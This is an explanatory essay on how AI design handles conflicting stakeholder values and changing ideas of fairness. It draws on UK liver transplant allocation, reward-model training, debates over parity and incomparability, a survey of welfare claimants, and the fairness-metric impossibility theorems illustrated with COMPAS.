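# Conflicting Stakeholder Values in AI Design and Whether AI Can Adapt to Changing Ideas of Fairness

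## Stakeholders, values and design choices

An AI system usually affects many people, and those people often want incompatible things from it. Their ideas of what is good or fair also change over time, while the system keeps applying its designers' earlier choices. Several fields deal with these problems. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Value sensitive design, which researchers have developed since the mid-1990s, brings human values into every stage of designing a technology. Participatory design involves the people a technology affects in designing it.

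### Stakeholders

The word *stakeholder* entered the study of organisations in 1984, when R. Edward Freeman used it to rethink corporate strategy. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) recounts the wide definition, under which a company's stakeholders are everyone who can affect its purpose or be affected by its pursuit of that purpose. A narrow definition includes only those whose support the company needs to exist. Work on AI mostly needs the wide definition, because a system can harm people who have no power over its owner.

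*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are still affected by it.

Suppose a hospital may give each donor liver it receives to any suitable patient on its own waiting list. Part of the British system works this way. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Now suppose the hospital installs a program that ranks the waiting patients for each liver. The surgeons and coordinators who read the ranking are the program's direct stakeholders. The patients have the most to lose, but they are indirect stakeholders because they don't use the program. Donor families are indirect stakeholders too, and so are sick people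 whom no doctor ever refers for a transplant.

"Direct" here means having contact with the system, not having a lot at stake. Ajmani and colleagues instead call people "primary" stakeholders if a system clearly and directly affects them, which would include the patients, and "secondary" if their tie is looser, such as people whose data went into training. They also ask whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once a system is open to the public. As a practical limit, Friedman and colleagues say designers should give reasons for including some groups and leaving out others.

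### Values and preferences

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on moral matters. Privacy and equality are examples. A preference is narrower. It is a person's ranking of one option over another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses as "A prefers X to Y". A preference may reflect a value, or only a habit or a misunderstanding.

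The same preference can also rest on different values. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people explained how they would choose between patients who need a kidney. Some considered a patient's lifestyle to judge whether the patient would look after the new organ. Others considered it because they held past irresponsible conduct against the patient. Both groups might rank a heavy smoker below a non-smoker. If the smoker had quit ten years ago, people concerned about the organ's future would have a reason to change that ranking, but people assigning blame might not. A record of their original choices would not show who would change the ranking.

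Alignment researchers nevertheless work mostly with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 highly cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is not very reliable, because pairs of annotators agreed on that question only about half the time, compared with 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences.

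*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that preferences lose the meaning of the values behind them, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that they "bundle values with other signals indiscriminately". Still, there is a good practical reason to rely on preferences, which are easy to collect and compare. When people try to state their values, they often produce something as vague as "The AI should be fun", an example from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). That paper asks that any statement of values be clear enough for someone to judge a model's behaviour by it, but few statements meet this standard.

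A value conflict, called a "value tension" in value sensitive design, arises when serving one value, or one stakeholder's values, means serving another less. Friedman and colleagues point out that these tensions occur within a single person as well as between groups, and that they change as the balance among people's values shifts.

### The idea of fairness and conceptions of it

Everyone with an interest in the hospital's program would probably agree that it should be fair, but they could still disagree about every patient. The philosopher John Rawls accounted for this kind of situation by separating the concept of justice from conceptions of it. *Justice, concept of* (2015) explains that people with different conceptions can agree that just institutions draw "no arbitrary distinctions" between persons and strike a "proper balance" between competing claims. The concept leaves open which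 distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and a conception specifies them.

The distinction also applies to fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* traces the general idea to a Roman legal definition, "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due", and draws from it the rule that relevantly similar cases deserve similar treatment. One conception bases what people are due on need, while others base it on desert or equality. So two surgeons can both accept the rule and disagree about whether a patient of 30 and a patient of 65 are relevantly similar.

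### Where values enter the organ-ranking program

The hospital has to choose a goal before anyone writes code. The United Kingdom's health service faced the same choice with its national liver allocation scheme, which began in 2018. The British Liver Trust describes three possible goals: giving priority to the sickest patients (need), to those who would live longest with the new liver (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra days of life from it (benefit). These goals "would each pick a different person", and the health service chose benefit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) sets out six objectives for allocating hearts, including the share of patients who receive a heart within a year and the transplant rate among people from disadvantaged communities.

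To forecast survival, the hospital's developers next collect records of past patients. Each record contains features, such as age and blood results, and a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict, in this case how long the patient lived. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. The developers repeatedly run the features through it, compare its output with the label, and adjust the numbers to reduce the gap. They then test the model on records they had held back. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes models that researchers built and tested in this way from registry data. A good test result means that the model predicts the label well, but not that the label was the right thing to predict.

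The British score shows how much can depend on the label. It counts survival over five years only, about 1,826 days. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, applied it to data from 1,808 patients of a Scottish transplant unit, with some synthetic values added. These were the median forecasts:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
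|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. With a transplant, both come close to the five-year ceiling, so nearly all the difference in benefit comes from how soon the model predicts they would die without one. Decades that a young patient might live beyond the fifth year add nothing to the score. In the scheme's favour, Attia and colleagues also note that waiting-list deaths fell in the short term after its introduction, and that death rates evened out across ages. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, treat the case as a warning about technical decisions that look minor.

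The hospital must also decide which features the model may use, and predictive power does not settle this. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that whether a patient was already in hospital was a statistically significant factor in the British score, but that the scheme set its weight to zero in May 2023 after a committee discussed it. Age is a harder case. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) used public feedback to assess a tool for kidney offers and found that, judged by that feedback, the tool was unfair by age. The paper defends the disparity on clinical grounds, because age is one of the strongest predictors of survival.

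The model's forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and the hospital has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate. If the model overestimates how long a patient can wait, that patient may die on the waiting list. If it overestimates survival after surgery, a liver goes to someone who gains little from it. The choice of goal also matters because, according to the British Liver Trust, doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant but find it difficult to predict how long someone will live after one. The mistakes may also fall more heavily on one group of patients than on another. Fairness metrics, which are statistical conditions on a system's outputs, are meant to detect this.

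To join the liver transplant list and be ranked, patients in Britain usually need a score of at least 49 on UKELD, a measure of severity. Attia and colleagues found that some older patients could earn a benefit score high enough to make an offer likely with a severity score below 49, whereas many younger patients needed one above 60. A uniform cut-off can therefore affect older and younger patients very differently when it is combined with a ranking.

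Finally, someone may want to challenge the result. Since 2011, the United Kingdom has had a National Appeals Panel for patients who fall outside the standard criteria for listing, as Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, calls for a different kind of appeal, against a patient's place in the ranking, in *NLOS* (2025), its response to a draft review of the national scheme. It also calls for patients to be able to see their own scores, since they can hardly contest a score they haven't seen.

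### How human comparisons train a language model

The liver model's label is whether a patient survived, which someone can look up. Chatbot developers train on people's judgments instead, because no registry contains the right answer to a request for advice.

They begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The result can continue a document but is not yet an assistant. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, call the dominant method of alignment. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In a common version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the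 predicted chance that a person will choose answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, also learn from comparisons but don't use a separate reward model.

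The person who picks an answer gives no reason for the choice. To explore what these reasons might be, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some of those who asked for it wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views included. The respondents were English-speaking online workers giving quick answers, so the percentages are a rough guide to what people worldwide want. The disagreement about what "truthful" means is harder to dismiss, and a single score per answer cannot record it.

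It also matters who makes the choices. Smart and colleagues quote the developers of an early OpenAI model, who acknowledged aligning it to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

### Two questions

Designers need a way to settle conflicts between stakeholders. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) lists surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators among those with a say over transplant policy, and warns that their stated preferences may not reflect their real ethical priorities. A hospital could let them vote, average their answers, or have them negotiate terms that most can accept. These procedures can produce different rankings from the same people.

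The other question is whether AI can understand and adapt to changing ideas of the good and the fair. A system can do one without the other. A spreadsheet with an editable weight for age adapts when someone changes the number, but it has no understanding of fairness. A chatbot might explain a new conception of fairness very well while the score that ranks the patients stays the same.

Adapting can mean three things. First, people can revise a system, as the British are now doing with their liver scheme. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review of the scheme was complete and that implementation would follow. Second, a system can follow a change that people have already made. If surgeons began to give age less weight, the hospital could retrain its model on their recent decisions and the ranking would change to match, though it would change just as readily if the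 surgeons had merely grown careless. Third, a system can propose a change itself, for instance by pointing out, before anyone complains, that a five-year horizon works against the young.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and machines. If that is right, adaptation depends on the people and institutions that must adjust the model as well as on the model itself, and they may be slower to adapt than it is. In September 2025, PSC Support complained that adjustments the liver scheme's overseers had already agreed to had still not been implemented after more than five years.

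## Kinds of conflict between stakeholders

Patients, surgeons and health officials can object to the same liver-transplant ranking for different reasons. The reasons matter because a remedy for one kind of disagreement may not help with another. Most disputes over an AI system involve at least one of four things: conflicting interests, disagreement about the facts, different weights on shared values, and different conceptions of a single value.

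### Interests, facts, weights and conceptions

Two patients at the same hospital who need the same liver have a conflict of interest. They may agree about how ill each of them is, and even about what a fair ranking would look like, but each still wants to live. A second liver would end the conflict. Without one, they need a rule or procedure that the loser has reason to accept, and a more accurate program doesn't supply that. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can be almost perfectly accurate and transparent and still serve one group's goals at the expense of another's.

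Some disagreements between stakeholders are about facts rather than values. Officials in the United States, for example, have to decide how far a donated liver may travel. Sharing livers over a wider area gives very sick patients access to them wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit and may deteriorate. Two officials who both want as few deaths as possible might disagree about whether wider sharing would reduce deaths or increase them. Evidence can settle that disagreement. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Bertsimas and colleagues used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of possible policies and counted the deaths under each.

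Now suppose that, after seeing the simulation, both officials agree that wider sharing would lead to a few more deaths in total but make access much more equal between regions. Both care about saving lives and about equality, but they weigh these values differently, and only one thinks the gain in equality is worth the extra deaths. Running the simulation again would make the forecast more precise but wouldn't settle their disagreement. One of them has to persuade the other, or they have to compromise or accept a vote.

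People can also mean different things by the same value. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it because jobs and prosperity are good for the community, while another opposes it because pollution is bad. Figures on jobs and emissions wouldn't resolve this, because the two disagree about what the good of a community is. They could argue about that directly, or they could agree to treat prosperity and a clean environment as separate goals, but then they would have to decide how much weight each gets.

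Data can settle a disagreement about facts by helping people predict what each option would do, but in the other three cases people could agree on every prediction and still disagree about what to choose. Real disputes are usually mixed, so data often help indirectly. If the factory turned out to create no jobs, for example, its defender might stop supporting it. Surveys can also measure how much weight people put on equality, but if 60% favour the more equal policy, that alone doesn't give the other 40% a reason to accept it. Tzeng and Dignum accordingly treat combining people's values as a normative problem and not merely one of optimisation.

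### Pareto improvements

Stakeholders should find it easy to agree on changes that make at least one person better off and no one worse off, which economists call Pareto improvements. Suppose a hospital throws away a liver because it matches nobody on the hospital's own list. Sending the liver to a matching patient elsewhere would be a Pareto improvement.

Opportunities for Pareto improvements run out quickly. Suppose there are ten livers and thirty patients, and any patient could use any liver. Once all ten livers have recipients, the hospital can help another patient only by taking a liver away from someone. There are about 30 million ways to choose the ten recipients, and none is a Pareto improvement on any other. Even giving all ten livers to the surgeons' relatives would be Pareto efficient.

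Engineers apply the same idea to objectives instead of people. Bertsimas and colleagues compared simulated policies on total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how transplants were spread across levels of severity. They could rule out any policy that another policy beat on one measure without doing worse on the rest. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier, and the researchers left the choice among them to policymakers.

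Wang stresses that some options on the frontier can still be far better than others. If one policy saves a hundred more lives than another but requires flying livers one mile further, neither is better on every measure, so both stay on the frontier, even though almost everyone would choose the first.

### Values without a common measure

Choosing among the remaining policies would be easier if lives and equality were both amounts of some more basic good. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin deny that all values reduce to one. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin argued that people have many genuine goals that can conflict, so choosing between them may mean losing something of real worth.

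Philosophers often express this by calling values incommensurable, but they use the word in different ways, which *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* describes as "terminological confusion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives a sense in which values such as liberty and equality are incommensurable if they have no common measure. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the word for options that are incomparable, meaning that neither seems at least as good as the other.

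The difference matters because people can often compare things that have no common unit. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *Hard Choices* (2017) that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement is clearly worth more. She concludes that the lack of a common unit can't be what makes a choice hard.

### The small-improvement argument

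Some choices seem to have no best option. Here are three invented policies for allocating livers. A life-year is one extra year of life for one patient, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest regional chances of a transplant.

| Policy | Life-years saved each year | Gap between regions |
|---|---|---|
| E (more equal) | 9,000 | 5 percentage points |
| E+ (E, slightly improved) | 9,010 | 5 percentage points |
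| L (more life-years) | 10,000 | 25 percentage points |

Many people would find neither E nor L better overall. It is tempting to conclude that the two are equally good. The small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa put forward in 1974 and Raz and Chang later developed, is meant to rule that out:

1. As an allocation policy, E is neither better nor worse than L.
2. E+ is better than E, because it saves ten more life-years and is otherwise the same.
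3. E+ is not better than L.
4. If E and L were equally good, anything better than E would also be better than L. E+ would then be better than L, which contradicts step 3. So E and L are not equally good.
5. So E is not better than L, not worse than L, and not equally good.

Ten life-years don't seem to settle the choice between E and L, whereas a few extra grams in one of two balanced bags of flour would tip the scale.

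The argument is for people who care about both values but have no exact exchange rate between them. Someone with such a rate would reject steps 1 and 3, on which the argument depends. For example, L saves 1,000 more life-years than E, but its gap is 20 points wider. Someone who values narrowing the gap by one point at exactly 50 life-years must say that E and L are equally good and that E+ is better than both.

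Raz concluded that options like these are incomparable, but that people can still choose between them rationally. He argued that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear is enough to make choosing it rational. Chang objects that if this desire was relevant, it should have counted from the start and made the pear the better option, and that if it was not, bringing it in later changes the question.

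### Parity

Chang herself argues that two options can compare in a fourth way, which she calls parity. She describes a difference in value by its size and direction. When one option is better, the difference is greater than zero and favours that option. When two options are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither. She thinks this happens when options are very different in kind but similarly valuable overall, like two essays that both deserve a B for quite different reasons.

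If two options are equally good, it is fine to choose between them by tossing a coin. But Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that when options are on a par, how they compare never makes it permissible to decide that way. A person can instead commit to one option, and she thinks the commitment creates a new reason to choose it. Wang disagrees about the coin toss, at least for minor choices, such as whether to take a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona.

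Chang developed the idea for a single person or authority. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) extends it to groups of stakeholders. It proposes that developers look for hard choices in advance and resolve them through stakeholders' feedback, instead of choosing on their behalf. The extension is not straightforward. Someone who commits to a career in philosophy bears the consequences, but if a health minister commits to policy L, patients in the worst-served region bear them, and it isn't obvious why the minister's commitment should give those patients a reason to accept the result.

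### AI that gives every option a number

A program that gives each option a single score can't represent two options as being on a par, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang says that if developers keep building AI this way, "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment". Asked whether the damage would be limited to hard choices, where neither option is bad anyway, she compares such an AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be good, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

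The human comparisons used to train a reward model have the same limitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people generally can't reply that the two answers are incomparable. If half the annotators choose answer A and half choose answer B, a reward model will learn to give both about the same score, whether the annotators thought the answers equally good, weren't sure, or found them on a par and picked one arbitrarily.

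Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and pass them to people. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, her team is working on recruitment software that would alert the hiring committee when candidates are on a par. The committee would then decide which values matter most, and its decision would shape how the program works in future. The one-year project used simplified models, so it is far from a test in a real hiring department.

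Wang shares the concern but thinks Chang has not said which AI systems she means, or why they should have to recognise hard choices when nobody expects this of ordinary software. Wang argues that when a language model labels a choice as hard, it is only predicting what people would say, from data that rarely distinguish parity from indifference or doubt. Handing every hard choice to a person would also be dangerous in a self-driving car, where there is no time to consult anyone. It would suit allocation policies much better, because officials can take months to choose one.

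Wang suggests giving a program several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard if they rank the options differently. Suppose a reasonable person could value one point of the regional gap at anything from 40 to 60 life-years. At 40, L beats E by 200 life-years, and at 60, E beats L by 200, so the program would report a hard choice. It would also report a hard choice between E+ and L, although every model would rank E+ above E, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Wang has not tested the idea. Somebody would also have to set the reasonable range, and people could disagree about that too.

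### The reply that people are only uncertain

Perhaps one policy is better and people can't tell which. Suppose L is better than E by the equivalent of 150 life-years, but people can't reliably detect differences smaller than 300. They would find neither policy better, even after a small improvement to E. This is the reaction the small-improvement argument describes, yet the policies were comparable all along. On this view, anyone who accepts steps 1 and 3 is confusing "neither seems better" with "neither is better".

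Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely, because you are the authority on which dessert tastes better to you right now. You might taste lemon sorbet and apple pie and find neither tastier, then add whipped cream to the pie and still find neither tastier, even though the cream clearly improved the pie. Chang argues that if missing information doesn't explain this case, it may not explain the others. But nobody has that kind of authority over which transplant policy is better. For such cases, she says people can be certain enough to act, as when you don't go back to check the kitchen lights because you are sure enough that you turned them off. She also accepts that higher stakes require more confidence, which makes it harder to be certain enough about a policy that decides who lives.

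Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, adds that people who attribute hard cases to ignorance have simply assumed that comparable things must be better, worse or equal. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend that assumption. They start from the logic of words like "more" and "better", by which if the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, the soup is better than the dessert. The same reasoning works even with a made-up adjective. They argue that this logic also includes the rule that if two things can both be assessed for how good they are, at least one is at least as good as the other. If they are right, parity is impossible. They acknowledge that many philosophers, especially ethicists, reject the rule.

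A designer can have the program flag the choice between E and L without settling whether the two are on a par or people are merely unsure which is better. In either case, putting L first because of a tiny difference in score gives a false impression of precision. The two views differ about what to do after the program flags the choice. If people are unsure, further study might help. If the policies are on a par, it won't, and someone has to decide what to stand for.

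### What benefit claimants want and what others think they want

Whoever makes that decision may misjudge the people it affects. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied this in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. They ran three surveys about AI that would decide welfare applications faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people.

The first survey had 987 participants in the United States, about 20% of whom were claiming benefits. Each participant considered 36 combinations of speed and error, in which the AI would decide one to six weeks sooner than the usual eight weeks, with 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. For each combination, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought a member of the other group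 would. The second survey did much the same with 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, nearly half of them claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. This time, participants earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction of the other group's answers.

| Average difference, in points out of 100 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| How much less claimants favoured the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 | 5.7 |
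| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' support | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' support | 4.8 | 0.9 |

In the American survey, non-claimants' error in predicting claimants' answers was about as large as the real gap between the groups, so in effect they expected claimants to feel as they did. British non-claimants did only a little better, even with money at stake, and Dong and colleagues found no evidence that having claimed benefits before or knowing a claimant improved their predictions. Only British claimants predicted the other group's answers almost perfectly, so the evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse comes mainly from the British survey.

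Some British participants were told that a rejected claimant could appeal to a person. This had no significant effect on their preferences, although the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says it slightly increased trust.

In the third survey, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and error rate. Both groups cared much more about avoiding wrongful rejections than about speed. But claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the groups' weights on accuracy differed by only 9%. This looks like a conflict over how to weigh shared values, because everyone saw the same figures for each program. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed and accuracy, and claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy.

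The gaps between the groups are modest. When British participants rated an AI exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, their answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points, much larger than the difference between the two groups' averages. The first two surveys date from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

An overall average can hide a modest gap between two groups when one is much larger. If a fifth of the population claims benefits and the groups differ by 5.9 points, the average is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 points from the claimants'. Dong and colleagues advise governments to involve claimants in designing these systems, because neither average opinion nor other people's sympathy is a reliable guide to what claimants want.

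## Definitions of fairness that cannot all be satisfied

A government that wanted to divide an AI's wrongful rejections of welfare claims fairly between two groups of applicants could compare the share of each group's eligible applicants whom the AI rejects, or the share of each group's rejections that are mistaken. These comparisons correspond to different fairness metrics, and an AI can do equally well for both groups on one and very unequally on the other.

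### What the metrics compare

Suppose a court has a program that flags defendants as high risk when it predicts that they will reoffend. A false positive is a flagged defendant who does not reoffend, and a false negative is an unflagged defendant who does. A group's base rate is the share of its members who reoffend. Each of the common metrics requires one quantity to be the same in every group:

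| Metric | Quantity that must be equal |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all defendants whom the program flags |
| Equal false positive rates | Share flagged among defendants who do not reoffend |
| Equal false negative rates | Share not flagged among defendants who reoffend |
| Equal predictive value | Share who reoffend among flagged defendants |
| Calibration | Share who reoffend among defendants with the same risk score, for every score |

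Demographic parity requires benefits and burdens to fall on groups in proportion to their size. It tends to serve groups that employers or universities have long turned away. American employment law has a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Demographic parity is also easy to check because it doesn't depend on reliable data about true outcomes (Bargh, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). But ignoring outcomes can backfire. Binns notes in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) that if men reoffend more often than women, enforcing parity could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk.

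Equal error rates are based on the idea that people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake. Equal false positive rates protect defendants who would not reoffend. Equal false negative rates matter more to possible victims or, if the program selects people for help, to those who need it.

Equal predictive value means that a flag indicates the same risk in every group, and calibration means that a score does. Both mainly serve the judge who has to act on the flag or score. They can also protect defendants, because if a score of 7 meant a higher risk in one group, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat that group more harshly. A calibrated program will still have unequal predictive values if one group's flagged members mostly have very high scores and the other's mostly score just over the threshold.

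Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires similar people to receive similar predictions. It supports the complaint of a defendant who scored higher than someone with the same record. Someone still has to decide which similarities count, as with the liver patients aged 30 and 65. Individual fairness can also conflict with the group metrics. If the court used different thresholds to flag the same share of each group, two defendants with identical records could get different labels.

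### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities constrain one another within any group:

- p is the base rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffend.

In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Another (1 − p)N do not reoffend, and the program wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of those. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. So:

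(1 − p)N × FPR = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × pN(1 − FNR)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. Unequal base rates then force unequal false positive rates. Here is an example with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
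|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffend, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The program's flags are right 80% of the time in both groups, and it fails to flag a fifth of reoffenders in both. Yet people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, they will serve almost two months longer on average than those counterparts.

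The court can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up equal PPVs or equal FNRs. If it keeps the PPV at 0.8 and lowers group A's false positive rate to 5%, the program can wrongly flag only 25 people in group A. It can then correctly flag only 100, which leaves 400 reoffenders unflagged instead of 100. If the court instead keeps the FNR at 0.2 and lets group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, the program would wrongly flag 160 people in group B instead of 40, and only half of the flags in that group would be correct.

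Demographic parity, which requires the program to flag the same share of each group, adds another conflict. With a false negative rate of 0.2 and equal error rates in both groups, the program could meet this requirement only by also flagging 80% of the people who don't reoffend, which would make it no better than a lottery. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves more generally that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration.

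Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They required scores to be calibrated within each group. They also required people who reoffend to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and people who do not reoffend to have the same average score, x, in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). With the base rates above, group A requires x = 1 − y and group B requires x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means that the program predicts perfectly.

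The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Chouldechova's formula also allows for a program that misses some reoffenders but never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Few real programs come close to that. Replacing the program with a judge would not remove the conflict, because the proofs apply to any method of prediction.

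### The COMPAS dispute

Matsui Smola and Smola trace conflicts like these to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, long before machine learning became common. The argument became famous in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

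Both were right about the numbers. In Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups would still give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

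The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that both sides could also appeal to the rule that like cases should be treated alike. ProPublica counted people who had not reoffended as like cases, while Northpointe counted people with the same score.

The base rates are also open to question. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded racial gap in reoffending is larger than the real one. That error would affect both equal error rates and calibration, because both are measured against arrest records.

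### Whether fairness requires every metric

Some philosophers reply that the theorems are less troubling than they look, because some of the metrics are not requirements of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that equal false positive rates don't measure any aspect of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) uses an example about coins to extend the argument to other metrics.

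Each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A program reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could predict better. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
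| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, yet the program violates every metric in the earlier table except calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates, unequal predictive values and a lack of demographic parity may be evidence of unfairness but do not amount to it.

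This is a good argument against treating any gap in error rates as proof of bias, but it is harder to apply to courts. Hedden acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land. A reply to Hedden, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary, accepts that the metrics are not necessary for every system but argues that the coin case does not apply to most automated decision-making today. On that view, some of the metrics might still be necessary for some widely used systems.

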